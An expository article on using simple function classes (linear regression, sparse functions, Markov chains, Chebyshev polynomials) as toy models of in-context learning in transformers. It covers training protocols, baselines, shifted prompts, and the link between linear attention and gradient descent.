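# Simple function classes as toy models of in-context learning in transformers

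## In-context learning and the experiment that trains a small transformer on functions

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to get better at a task from examples in its prompt, while the model's weights stay unchanged. The usual illustration is a prompt that pairs French words with English ones and breaks off before the last answer:

> maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A capable model continues with "dog". Nothing in the prompt names the task, so the model has to infer it from the two finished pairs. To find out how this works, researchers have replaced tasks like translation with mathematical functions. They train a small network from scratch on prompts made of a function's inputs and outputs, then test how well it predicts the output for a new input. The functions come from a function class, which is a family of functions (such as all linear functions) with a rule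 for drawing one at random.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current language models are transformers, networks whose layers pass information between tokens through attention. In an attention step, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the network compares each token with the earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds up information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. Pretraining is the long first phase in which an optimiser adjusts the network's own weights until it predicts the next token well across a large body of text. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3, the model that drew wide attention to in-context learning in 2020, on 300 billion tokens, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). When the finished model reads a prompt, only its activations change, so anything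 it learns from the examples must be held in those activations and is lost when the prompt is gone.

### A narrow and a wide sense of the term

In the narrow sense, in-context learning means that a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, by placing typically 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, about as many as its 2,048-token window would hold. They called this few-shot learning. They used "one-shot" for a prompt with one example and "zero-shot" for a prompt with an instruction but no examples. Fine-tuning, the alternative, changes the model's weights and usually needs thousands of labelled examples for each task.

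Other researchers use the term much more broadly. A model predicts text late in a document better than text near the beginning because it has more context, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) treats this improvement as in-context learning. The paper's score is the model's loss (its prediction error) on the 500th token minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. This measure is convenient because it requires no choice of task, but for the same reason it cannot isolate any particular behaviour.

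Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, go further and count any sequence in which the context does real work, meaning that the best predictor with access to the whole context beats the best predictor that sees only the current item and its position. Working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that does not fit in a suitcase then qualifies, as does following an instruction or playing a role. Even coin tossing qualifies. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), a network trains on sequences of tosses from a set of biased coins, and its predictions for a given coin improve as the tosses reveal which coin is in use. (Given a fair coin, the same network at first gets worse, since the first heads or tails points towards a bias that is not there.)

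Toy experiments on function classes mostly use the narrow sense of in-context learning, which is learning from input-output pairs. Their results may carry over to few-shot prompts without helping to explain how a model follows instructions. Lampinen and colleagues complain that theoretical work has concentrated on the few-shot case, while language models adapt to their context in many other ways.

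### Does the model learn the task or look it up?

GPT-3 had certainly seen French and English in training, so the two examples in the translation prompt may have taught it nothing about translation and only indicated which of many familiar tasks was wanted. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell from their results whether few-shot learning acquires a new task "from scratch" or recognises one from training. They expected the answer to vary by task. They argued that translation must come from pretraining, whereas unscrambling words or using a made-up word looked more likely to be learned from the prompt.

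There is evidence that lookup does happen. Lampinen and colleagues point to cases in which a model performs a task accurately even though the examples in the prompt have random answers. Random answers could hardly teach the task, but the examples still show what kind of question is coming. In such cases the model relies on in-weights learning, which is what it stored in its weights during training and can use without examples.

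The two possibilities go by several pairs of names. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, distinguish skill recognition from skill learning, and Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, distinguish retrieval from "true" in-context learning. The original definition of in-context learning covers both, but *The Prompt Report* (2024) notes that practitioners often use the term as if it meant learning something new, so when a model is said to "learn in context", it is worth checking which is meant.

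This question is hard to settle by testing a large language model, because an experimenter who invents a task can rarely show that nothing similar appeared among the hundreds of billions of training tokens. Experimenters can avoid this problem by training a model only on data they created.

### The protocol, step by step

Most later work adopts or modifies the version of this experiment that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues introduced in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Their contribution was to pose in-context learning as a well-defined problem about a function class. As they acknowledge, Müller and colleagues had already trained transformers to approximate Bayesian inference from examples in the input, and the wider idea of training a model to learn (meta-learning) goes back to the 1980s.

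1. Draw a function $f$ from the class, according to a fixed distribution $D_{\mathcal F}$. For linear functions $f(x) = w^\top x$ this means drawing the weight vector $w$ from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, with $d = 20$ in the main experiments.
2. Draw inputs $x_1, \dots, x_{k+1}$ independently from a second distribution $D_{\mathcal X}$, also a standard Gaussian.
3. Compute the outputs and interleave them with the inputs, which gives the prompt $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots, x_{k+1}, f(x_{k+1})$.
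4. At each input, let the transformer predict the output from everything that precedes it in the prompt, and measure the squared error.
5. Adjust the transformer's weights to lower the average error, discard the function, and begin again with a new one.

Suppose the inputs are two-dimensional and the draw gives $w = (2, -1)$. The prompt might show the input $(1, 0)$ with output 2 and the input $(0, 1)$ with output −1, followed by the query $(3, 2)$. The right answer is $2 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 2 = 4$. The prompt doesn't include $w$, and the next prompt will use a different one, so no single $w$ is worth storing in the transformer's weights. The weights can usefully store a procedure for computing a prediction from the examples.

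Success has a formal definition. Let $P = (x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}})$ be a prompt with $k$ examples and a query. A model $M$ in-context learns the class up to error $\epsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ell\left(M(P),\, f(x_{\text{query}})\right)\right] \le \epsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is a loss such as the squared error and the average runs over random functions and random inputs. Several things follow from this wording. The definition is relative to $D_{\mathcal F}$ and $D_{\mathcal X}$, so a model can satisfy it and still fail on a shifted prompt, one drawn from a different distribution than the training prompts. Because it averages, it allows bad failures on a small share of the functions. It also ignores how the model was made and how the prediction comes about: a model that had stored every function in the class and merely looked up the right one would pass. The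 definition alone therefore does not answer the doubt about lookup. What makes lookup implausible is a distribution $D_{\mathcal F}$ so broad that the function in a test prompt is practically never one from training.

The training loss is closely related. Write $P^i$ for the beginning of a prompt that contains the first $i$ examples and then the next input, $x_{i+1}$. Let $e_i$ be the squared error of the prediction that the model, with weights $\theta$, makes from $P^i$. Training looks for the weights that make the mean of these errors, averaged over random prompts, as small as possible:

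$$\frac{e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_k}{k+1}, \qquad e_i = \left(f(x_{i+1}) - M_\theta(P^i)\right)^2.$$

The loss averages over every number of examples from zero to $k$, whereas the definition fixes a single number. A trained model must therefore make predictions from any number of examples up to $k$, and a single run over a prompt gives its whole learning curve. A language model is similarly trained to predict every token from the ones before it. Here, however, the loss skips positions where the next item is an input, because the inputs are drawn at random and the model would learn nothing from predicting them.

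### The network and its training

The learner is a transformer of the GPT-2 family with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and an internal vector of 256 numbers at each position. It has 9.5 million parameters, roughly 18,000 times fewer than GPT-3, but is still fairly deep for this line of work, since most studies use fewer than six layers, according to Mao and colleagues. The model has no vocabulary and instead reads a sequence of vectors in which inputs and outputs alternate, with each output padded with zeros to the length of an input. One learned linear map converts these vectors to the network's internal size, and a second converts the network's vector at each input position into a single number, the prediction.

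Garg and colleagues trained the model for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts at each step, so it saw 32 million functions, each once. A full-length prompt for linear functions in $d$ dimensions holds $2d + 1$ pairs, or 41 when $d = 20$. Decision trees and small neural networks take more examples to identify, so their full-length prompts hold $5d + 1$ pairs, or 101.

Training follows a curriculum, a schedule that moves from easy prompts to hard ones. At first, a prompt has 11 pairs, and all but the first 5 coordinates of every input are zero. Every 2,000 steps, one more coordinate is allowed to be nonzero and the prompt grows by two pairs. (For trees and networks, prompts start with 26 pairs and gain five at a time.) In 20 dimensions, the schedule reaches full size after 30,000 steps, so the remaining 94% of training uses full-size prompts.

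The curriculum speeds up training, often making it about four times faster in 20 or more dimensions. Without it, the loss stays flat for a long stretch, whose length varies a good deal between runs, and then drops suddenly. In 50 dimensions without the curriculum, the loss hardly moved within the 500,000 steps. In 20 dimensions, the final model was much the same either way. Someone who wants to study how in-context learning first appears during training should probably leave the curriculum out, because it removes the plateau and drop they would want to watch. The curriculum also creates additional prompts, since setting some coordinates to zero makes a different prompt, so Garg and colleagues switched it off when they limited how many distinct prompts the model saw.

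### Normalised error

Normalised error is the squared error divided by the average squared error of a model that always predicts zero. This accounts for the size of the outputs, so that always predicting zero scores 1 and perfect prediction scores 0. For the linear functions above, the average of $(w^\top x)^2$ is $d = 20$, so the divisor is 20. Other function classes need different divisors. If only 3 of the 20 weights are nonzero, for instance, the outputs are smaller and the divisor is 3.

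Whether a score is good depends on the number of examples. When the number of examples $k$ is smaller than the dimension $d$, they don't fully determine $w$, and the best achievable normalised error for noiseless linear functions is $1 - k/d$ on average. In 20 dimensions, an average error of 0.5 is therefore the best possible after 10 examples but poor after 40, which are enough to determine $w$.

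### What the protocol buys

The main advantage of using simple function classes is that researchers can compare the transformer with a known best predictor. Once they choose the distributions of functions and inputs, there is a Bayes-optimal predictor, the rule with the lowest expected error under those distributions. For noiseless linear functions with Gaussian weights, this is least squares, the standard linear fit (when several fits are perfect, the one with the smallest weights). Researchers can then measure how far the transformer falls short of the best possible score and check whether its individual predictions match those of a particular rule. Nobody knows the optimal predictor for few-shot translation. The advantage also varies across function classes. Efficient methods for learning decision trees are poorly understood, so a comparison there is only as good as the alternative methods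 researchers try.

Controlling the training data helps the experimenter test whether the model is only looking up functions it saw in training. The experimenter knows every one of those functions and can restrict their number, or test the model on functions of another kind. Garg and colleagues calculated that a learner that always chose the closest of its 32 million training functions would still have a normalised error of about 0.22 in 20 dimensions, however many examples the prompt contained. A learner with a much lower error has therefore done more than retrieve a stored function.

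The experiment also takes little compute. The standard run in 20 dimensions took 7 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the 50-dimensional run took 17. A research group can repeat it with several random seeds, or change one part of the setup at a time, which is not feasible when pretraining a large language model. However, as Mao and colleagues note, the network trains from scratch on the in-context task itself, which is not how a language model acquires the ability.

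### Target and learner

In these experiments, a neural network can be either the target, which is the function to be learned, or the learner, which is the trained network that reads the prompt. When Garg and colleagues use "two-layer neural networks" as a function class, each target is a small network with 100 hidden units and random weights that are never trained. Each target produces the outputs for only one prompt, and the transformer never has access to its weights. The transformer is the learner, as it was for linear functions.

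Garg and colleagues also trained a new two-layer network by gradient descent on the examples in a single prompt, as a baseline for the transformer's predictions. Unlike the transformer, this network changes its weights in response to the examples.

The learner need not be a transformer either. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) uses multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without attention, as the learners. This tests whether learning functions from examples requires attention at all. The transformer experiment instead uses two-layer perceptrons as target functions, to test how complicated a function a transformer can learn from examples.

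## What a function class must contain to answer a given question

The training protocol works with almost any function class, so anyone who wants to use it to explain something about language models has to choose one. A badly chosen class may lack the very thing to be explained. In linear regression, for example, nothing corresponds to a word whose meaning the model already knows, so a result about linear regression can't show how a model treats such words. It is safer to begin with the question and work towards the class, in this order:

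1. Write down the question about language models, in terms of behaviour that someone could measure. "How does in-context learning work?" is too broad to favour any class. "Does training on few tasks let a model learn new ones?" is narrow enough.
2. List the features that the toy must share with a language model for the question to make sense. To ask about few tasks, the experimenter needs a countable stock of training tasks and some tasks outside it.
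3. Find the simplest class that has these features and a known best predictor. Complications are expensive. According to Maleki and colleagues, most rigorous theory covers only linear regression or a single layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax.
4. Decide what is the same in all tasks and what varies. The network's weights can store whatever stays the same, and the prompt has to supply the rest.
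5. Choose baselines and shifted prompts. Each baseline should represent one possible explanation of the behaviour, and the shifted prompts should be ones on which the explanations give different predictions.
6. Name a measurement on a real language model that would show the toy to be wrong. This is best done before training anything, while it is still easy to change the class.

### What stays the same and what varies

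Plain linear regression leaves out the prior knowledge that a language model brings to a few-shot prompt, as Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, point out. They built a class that includes it:

$$y = w^\top \Phi(x) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is a neural network that transforms the input. The experimenter uses the same $\Phi$ in every prompt and draws a new weight vector $w$ for each one. A good learner should therefore store $\Phi$ in its weights and use the examples to find $w$. This class is more complicated than linear regression, but the optimal method is still known. It is ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights) on the transformed inputs $\Phi(x)$. Guo and colleagues found that trained transformers came close to this optimum, with the lower layers computing $\Phi$ and the upper layers doing the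 linear regression.

A smaller change can serve the same purpose. In *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025), the tasks are still linear functions, but their weight vectors all lie in one fixed subspace with fewer dimensions than the inputs. If the inputs have 20 dimensions and the subspace has three, a learner that has stored the subspace needs only three noiseless examples to determine the function, instead of 20. The difference directly measures how much the transformer's weights contribute.

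The rule for drawing tasks is also part of the class. Azizian and Hasan (2026) treat this rule as a design choice in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* and separate two sources of error. The model may fail to identify the right task from the prompt, or it may have generalised badly from its training data. In their theory, heavy-tailed distributions, which produce extreme tasks more often, make it easier to identify the task in a shifted prompt but harm generalisation when training data is scarce. An experimenter who draws every weight vector from a Gaussian can't observe this trade-off.

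### Why some classes leave little to store

*Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning Through Finetuning* (Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues, 2024) calls the earlier function classes "too unstructured" for studying alignment or fine-tuning. An argument from symmetry, which is this reference's and not the paper's, is one way to make this complaint precise.

Take linear functions $f(x) = w^\top x$ whose inputs and weights both come from an isotropic Gaussian, a distribution with the same spread in every direction. Let $R$ be a rotation. Rotating both the weights and the inputs leaves the output unchanged:

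$$(Rw)^\top (Rx) = w^\top R^\top R\, x = w^\top x.$$

In the earlier example with $w = (2, -1)$, a quarter turn changes $w$ to $(1, 2)$, the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the query $(3, 2)$ to $(-2, 3)$. The outputs are still 2 and −1, and the right answer is still 4. Because rotation doesn't change the Gaussians, the rotated prompt is as likely as the original, so the best predictor must give the same answer to both. Its answer can depend on the outputs, the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, but not on the inputs' absolute directions.

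The transformer's weights can usefully store the fact that the functions are linear, the dimension, the typical size of inputs and outputs, and the noise level. No direction is special, so the weights cannot usefully store which input features tend to matter more than others.

The random two-layer networks that Garg and colleagues used as targets are also symmetric under rotation. Each hidden unit's weight vector comes from an isotropic Gaussian, so rotating a network gives another equally likely network. These functions are much more complicated than linear ones, and a learner can store what their curves generally look like, but it still can't store anything about a particular direction. Replacing linear functions with random networks therefore adds complexity without adding much structure.

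For a very small learner, there is a proof. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, studied a single layer of linear attention. Its prediction can take the form

$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top\, \Theta \sum_i y_i x_i,$$

where $\Theta$ is a matrix that training can adjust, with 400 entries in 20 dimensions. With isotropic inputs and weights, the best $\Theta$ is one number times the identity matrix. The proof uses the rotation symmetry, since a matrix that stays the same under every rotation has to be a multiple of the identity. All that remains to learn is a single step size. If the inputs instead vary more in some directions than in others (and the weights vary inversely), the best layer stores a full matrix that corrects for this. With random Gaussian networks as targets, the best layer again has one number to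 learn. Mahankali and colleagues caution that this last result probably reflects the limits of the architecture, since one layer of linear attention could hardly exploit anything more complex in the outputs.

Similar reasoning applies to ordinary softmax attention. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that when inputs are distributed the same way in every direction, their attention-weighted average can only point along the direction the query selects.

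The tasks and the best predictor are rotationally symmetric, but a trained network may not be fully symmetric. For instance, the curriculum that Garg and colleagues used temporarily treats the first five coordinates differently from the rest. An experimenter can check for lasting effects by rotating a prompt and comparing the network's predictions before and after.

Other classes break rotational symmetry to different degrees. Rotating a weight vector with three nonzero entries usually gives one with 20 nonzero entries, so a class of sparse linear functions singles out the coordinate axes, as does a class of decision trees that split on the sign of one coordinate at a time. However, shuffling the coordinates in either class produces another equally likely function, so no coordinate is special. A transformer trained on the sparse class can store in its weights the fact that only three coordinates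 matter in each task, but not which three, because they vary between tasks.

A class of polynomials in one variable gives the weights more to store. Wilcoxson and colleagues sum the Chebyshev polynomials $T_0(x) = 1$, $T_1(x) = x$, $T_2(x) = 2x^2 - 1$ and so on up to degree 11, with random coefficients. The twelve polynomials are the same in every task and only the coefficients vary. The experimenter can also fix some coefficients to get a narrower family for fine-tuning. The symmetry argument supports the complaint about linear regression and random networks, and to a lesser extent about sparse functions and trees. It doesn't show that polynomials are the only remedy, since the fixed transformation of Guo and colleagues and the fixed subspace also give the weights something to store.

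### Classes and their features

Some questions depend on features that the regression classes above lack. Text consists of discrete symbols whose sequence matters, and Markov chains are the simplest class with both properties. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last symbol or the last few. The number of earlier symbols that affect these probabilities is the chain's order. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses chains from a finite task pool, so the experimenter controls how many tasks the network sees.

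Markov chains of different orders are also nested, because an order-1 chain is an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols don't matter. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), a transformer trained on both kinds identified the order from the prompt and used the simpler statistics when they were enough. A function class must contain nested sub-families to test whether a model favors simple explanations.

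Order can matter in regression too. The sequences in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) follow one linear rule up to an unknown point and another afterwards, so examples from before the change become misleading. Such sequences suit questions about prompts whose subject changes midway. Guo and colleagues have a variant in which each vector depends on the ones before it, which they consider closer to natural language.

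Behaviour is confined to one region when a rule changes only some outputs, much as a refusal policy should affect only some requests. Wilcoxson and colleagues imitate this by clamping, which replaces every output above a threshold with the threshold itself.

The table describes each class in its usual form.

| Class | Known optimum | Finite task pool | Discrete symbols | Knowledge shared across tasks | Nested sub-families | Behaviour confined to one region | Dependence on order |
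|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, new task in each prompt | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Linear regression, finite pool | yes | yes | no | list of tasks | no | no | no |
| Sparse linear functions | computable | no | no | axes only | no | no | no |
| Decision trees | no | no | no | axes only | no | yes, each leaf | no |
| Random two-layer networks | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
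| Fixed transformation, varying linear map | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | in one variant |
| Labelled classification | in some designs | yes | labels | yes | no | no | no |
| Markov chains | yes | yes | yes | list of tasks | yes, by order | no | yes |
| Regression with a change of rule | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Chebyshev polynomials | computable | no | no | yes | yes, by degree | with clamping | no |

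"Computable" means the best predictor is an average over a manageable list of cases. A function with three nonzero weights out of 20 has 1,140 possible sets of coordinates, and the polynomials have twelve possible degrees. A full decision tree with 15 splits on 20 coordinates has $20^{15}$ possible assignments of coordinates to splits, which is far too many to average over.

Several entries are easy to change. An experimenter can give any class a finite pool by drawing a limited number of functions in advance, and can clamp any numerical output, including that of a linear function. Adding one missing feature to a simple class is usually better than moving to a class with many features, because it leaves fewer possible causes for a surprising result.

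### Baselines and shifted prompts

A baseline is informative only if it has the same information as the learner. A transformer trained on decision trees can learn that only the signs of the inputs matter, but a standard tree-learning program can't, because it starts from scratch on each prompt. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) therefore gives its tree-learning baseline, XGBoost, only the signs. It also helps to know whether a baseline is optimal. Garg and colleagues compared their transformer with Lasso, a linear fit whose penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, on sparse functions. After five examples, the transformer's normalised error was 0.58 and Lasso's was 0.62, so Lasso can't be the best possible predictor there, and matching it would not have shown that the transformer was optimal.

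An experimenter can test several explanations at once by comparing the network with several baselines. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* uses four. Each counts either single symbols or pairs of symbols, and either predicts directly from these counts or uses them to identify which training chain produced the prompt. The network's predictions were closest to different baselines at different stages of training.

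Shifted prompts can help distinguish two baselines that agree on ordinary prompts. Garg and colleagues gave all the example inputs in a prompt the same pattern of signs and usually gave the query a different one. A learner that copies the answers of nearby examples would do badly on such prompts, while least squares would be unaffected. The transformer stayed close to least squares. The shift can also be in the tasks instead of the inputs, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies this mismatch with linear attention.

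### Does training on few tasks let a model learn new ones?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression with a finite pool of training tasks to study how task diversity affects in-context learning. They said they chose this setup because they could vary the number of training tasks directly and calculate the best predictor both for the tasks in the pool and for all possible tasks. The question doesn't involve nonlinear functions, discrete symbols or order, so a richer function class would have complicated the experiment without making the answer clearer.

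Each prompt is produced by one weight vector from a fixed pool or, in some test prompts, by a vector outside it. One baseline, the best predictor for the pool, averages the pool's vectors and gives more weight to those that fit the examples. The other baseline is ridge regression, which is best when any vector is possible.

The baselines can give different predictions when the test task is outside the pool. Suppose the pool contains only $(2, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the noise variance is 0.25, and the test task is $(0, 3)$. The prompt shows the input $(1, 0)$ with output 0 and the input $(0, 1)$ with output 3. The vector $(1, 1)$ fits these examples badly, but $(2, -1)$ fits them so much worse that the pool predictor relies almost entirely on $(1, 1)$. For the query $(0, 2)$, it predicts 2. Ridge regression estimates the weights as $(0, 2.4)$ and predicts 4.8, which is closer to the true value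 of 6. More examples would improve the ridge prediction further but would not change the pool prediction.

New tasks therefore serve as the shifted prompts, and the transformer's predictions on them show which baseline it resembles. In the experiments, it resembled the pool predictor when the pool was small and ridge regression when the pool was large enough. The two baselines are hard to tell apart when the pool is very large, so the experimenter needs pool sizes at which they still differ.

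The class also makes the learner easy to replace. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps the finite pool but swaps the transformer for kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from similarities between whole prompts.

To make the corresponding measurement on real language models, one would train them on different numbers of kinds of task, with the total number of examples fixed, and then test them with few-shot prompts for kinds they haven't seen. If greater variety made no difference, the finite pool of tasks would be a poor model of language models in this respect.

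### Why do wrong labels in the prompt often do little harm?

Linear regression can't reproduce the cases mentioned earlier, in which a language model does a task well even though the answers in its examples are random. Reversing the sign of every output in a regression prompt gives an ordinary prompt for the function with weights $-w$, which is exactly as likely as the original. The best predictor reverses its answer too, and the reversed outputs aren't wrong in any sense. If the outputs are random numbers, the prompt contains no information about $w$, and no predictor can do better than always answering zero.

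A finite pool of tasks doesn't help, because only the outputs indicate which stored task is in use. In a language prompt, by contrast, film reviews followed by the words "positive" and "negative" reveal the task even if the words are attached to the wrong reviews. The class of Guo and colleagues comes closer, since the weights store knowledge about the inputs. But the linear map is new in every prompt and its reversal is equally likely, so the outputs have no meaning of their own.

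To compare in-weights learning with in-context learning, a function class needs labels whose meanings the model can store in its weights. The simplest suitable class is classification in which an item keeps the same label through most of training, so the weights can store the pairing. Other training prompts assign new labels, so the model must also learn to read the examples. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) includes a classification task of this general type, and one of its reference predictors corresponds to in-weights learning.

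The natural baselines are a predictor that uses stored labels and ignores those in the prompt, and a predictor that uses only the prompt. They agree when the prompt's labels are correct. If there are two labels, swapping them throughout the prompt separates the baselines better than choosing them at random, because a model that uses the prompt will then give the opposite answer, while random labels would only reduce its accuracy to chance.

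An experimenter could test the explanation on a language model by replacing familiar label words with arbitrary ones and again attaching some of them to the wrong examples. If stored meanings protect the model, wrong labels should hurt performance more when the words are arbitrary. An equal drop in both conditions would count against the toy model.

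## Linear regression and the learning rule a transformer carries out

Linear regression is well suited to studying what calculation a trained transformer performs on the examples in its prompt, though it cannot model wrong labels. Textbooks give several methods for fitting a linear function, and an experimenter can compare the transformer's predictions with those of each method. In very small networks, the experimenter can also compare the weights. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about what the calculation is, partly because three claims are easy to confuse: that a transformer could carry out a certain rule, that training provably leads to that rule, and that a particular trained network follows it.

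### The best predictor

Let the entries of the weight vector $w$ be independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and let each output be $y_i = w^\top x_i$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Under squared error, the best guess at an unknown number is its average given everything known. The best prediction is therefore $\hat w^\top x_{\text{query}}$, where $\hat w$ is the average of $w$ given the examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $w$ given the examples is proportional to

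$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 - \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right).$$

The first term counts against weight vectors that fit the examples badly, and the second counts against long ones. The density is Gaussian in $w$, so its average is also its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

$$\hat w = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2.$$

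If the example inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs are the entries of a vector $y$, the two sums are $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. The rule is ridge regression with a penalty $\lambda$ equal to the ratio of the noise variance to the weight variance. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) use the formula as their benchmark for noisy prompts in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*

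The penalty shrinks to zero as the noise does, but it still affects the result when several weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, because the limiting solution is the shortest of them. If the only example is the input $(1, 0)$ with output 2, every vector $(2, c)$ fits, and the limiting solution is $(2, 0)$. This method is called minimum-norm least squares.

The same picture explains why its expected normalised error is $1 - k/d$. When $k < d$, $k$ examples with random inputs in $d$ dimensions determine the part of $w$ in the $k$ directions the inputs span. They give no information about the other $d - k$ directions, where the best guess is zero. If the weights have variance 1, the expected squared error on a Gaussian query is $d - k$, and dividing by $d$ gives the normalised error. In 20 dimensions, the best possible error therefore falls linearly from 1 with no examples to 0 with 20.

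### How close a trained transformer comes

The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues stayed near this line. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples, where least squares reaches 0, and 0.0006 after 40. Memorised weight vectors cannot explain such low error, since even the closest training vector would leave an error of about 0.22. A version trained on only 10,000 vectors did almost as well as the original, although the closest of those would leave an error of 0.5.

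Garg and colleagues also kept the examples fixed and took the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query. For a linear rule, this derivative is the rule's weight vector. The derivative pointed almost exactly along the part of $w$ that the examples determine, regardless of how many examples there were. For ordinary queries, then, the network behaves locally as if it had computed the least-squares weights.

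The network matches least squares less closely on shifted prompts. In the earlier test where all example inputs lie in one orthant, meaning they share one pattern of signs, the error was 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40. These errors are close to those of least squares in absolute terms, but the error after 40 examples is about seven times that on ordinary prompts. When all inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace, the network, like least squares, needed only about half as many examples as usual. Its error was 0.036 after 10 examples and 0.0014 after 20. When the inputs varied very unevenly, with variance proportional to $1/i^2$ in the $i$-th direction, the network matched least squares up to 10 examples and then stopped improving.

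Rescaling increased the error the most. The table gives the error after 40 examples when Garg and colleagues multiplied either the weights or the inputs by a constant. Least squares has zero error in every case.

| | × 1/3 | × 1/2 | unchanged | × 2 | × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rescaled | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs rescaled | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

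Whether 0.58 is a large error depends on the divisor. If it is the fixed 20 that Garg and colleagues use for ordinary prompts, always answering zero would give an error of 9 on tripled inputs and 0.11 on inputs cut to a third. The 0.30 on the smaller inputs would then be the worse failure, because answering zero would have done better.

Noise gives a more useful comparison because least squares and ridge regression respond to it differently. With about as many examples as dimensions, least squares fits the noise in the outputs exactly, so its error peaks near 20 examples. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty avoids the peak. When Garg and colleagues added noise of variance 1 to the outputs, their transformer, which had been trained without noise, showed a similar peak. It applied a rule suited to its training prompts even where a different rule would have predicted better.

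Larger networks had lower error under most shifts. As size increased from 0.2 to 9.5 million parameters, error on uneven inputs and one-orthant prompts fell considerably, even where error on ordinary prompts hardly changed. Rescaled inputs were an exception, with no clear trend and large differences between random seeds. A small network's failure on a shifted prompt is therefore weak evidence that a larger one would fail too.

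### One layer of linear attention as one gradient step

Gradient descent is a general way of fitting weights. It starts from a guess and repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Take half the sum of the squared errors on the examples, and start from $w = 0$. One step of size $\eta$ leads to the weights $w_1$ and the prediction $\hat y$:

$$w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \hat y = w_1^\top x_{\text{query}} = \eta \sum_i y_i \left(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}\right).$$

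A layer of linear attention also computes the last expression. It takes the dot product of each example's input with the query, $x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$, multiplies $y_i$ by the result, and sums over the examples. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote out the matrices that do this. Each token holds an example's input and output together, and the query's token has a zero in place of the output. The matrices used for the comparison act only on the input part, the matrix that produces the values acts only on the output part, and a final factor sets the step size. The layer computes the prediction directly from the examples, without explicitly computing $w_1$.

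Suppose the prompt shows the input $(1, 0)$ with output 1 and the input $(0, 1)$ with output 2, so the true weights are $(1, 2)$. A step of size 1 gives $1 \cdot (1, 0) + 2 \cdot (0, 1) = (1, 2)$, and these weights give the correct output for every query.

Now replace the second example by the input $(1, 1)$ with output 3. The true weights are still $(1, 2)$, but the step gives

$$\eta\left[1 \cdot (1, 0) + 3 \cdot (1, 1)\right] = \eta\,(4, 3).$$

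The right answer is 1 for the query $(1, 0)$, which requires $\eta = 1/4$, and 2 for the query $(0, 1)$, which requires $\eta = 2/3$, so no single step size works for both. This happens because the inputs overlap and the step counts their shared direction twice.

One remedy is preconditioning, which means multiplying the step by a matrix that corrects for the overlap. The ideal matrix here is the inverse of $X^\top X$, and it turns $(4, 3)$ into exactly $(1, 2)$:

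$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

However, this inverse depends on the inputs in the prompt, while the layer's weights are the same for all prompts. The layer can therefore store only a matrix that works well on average across prompts.

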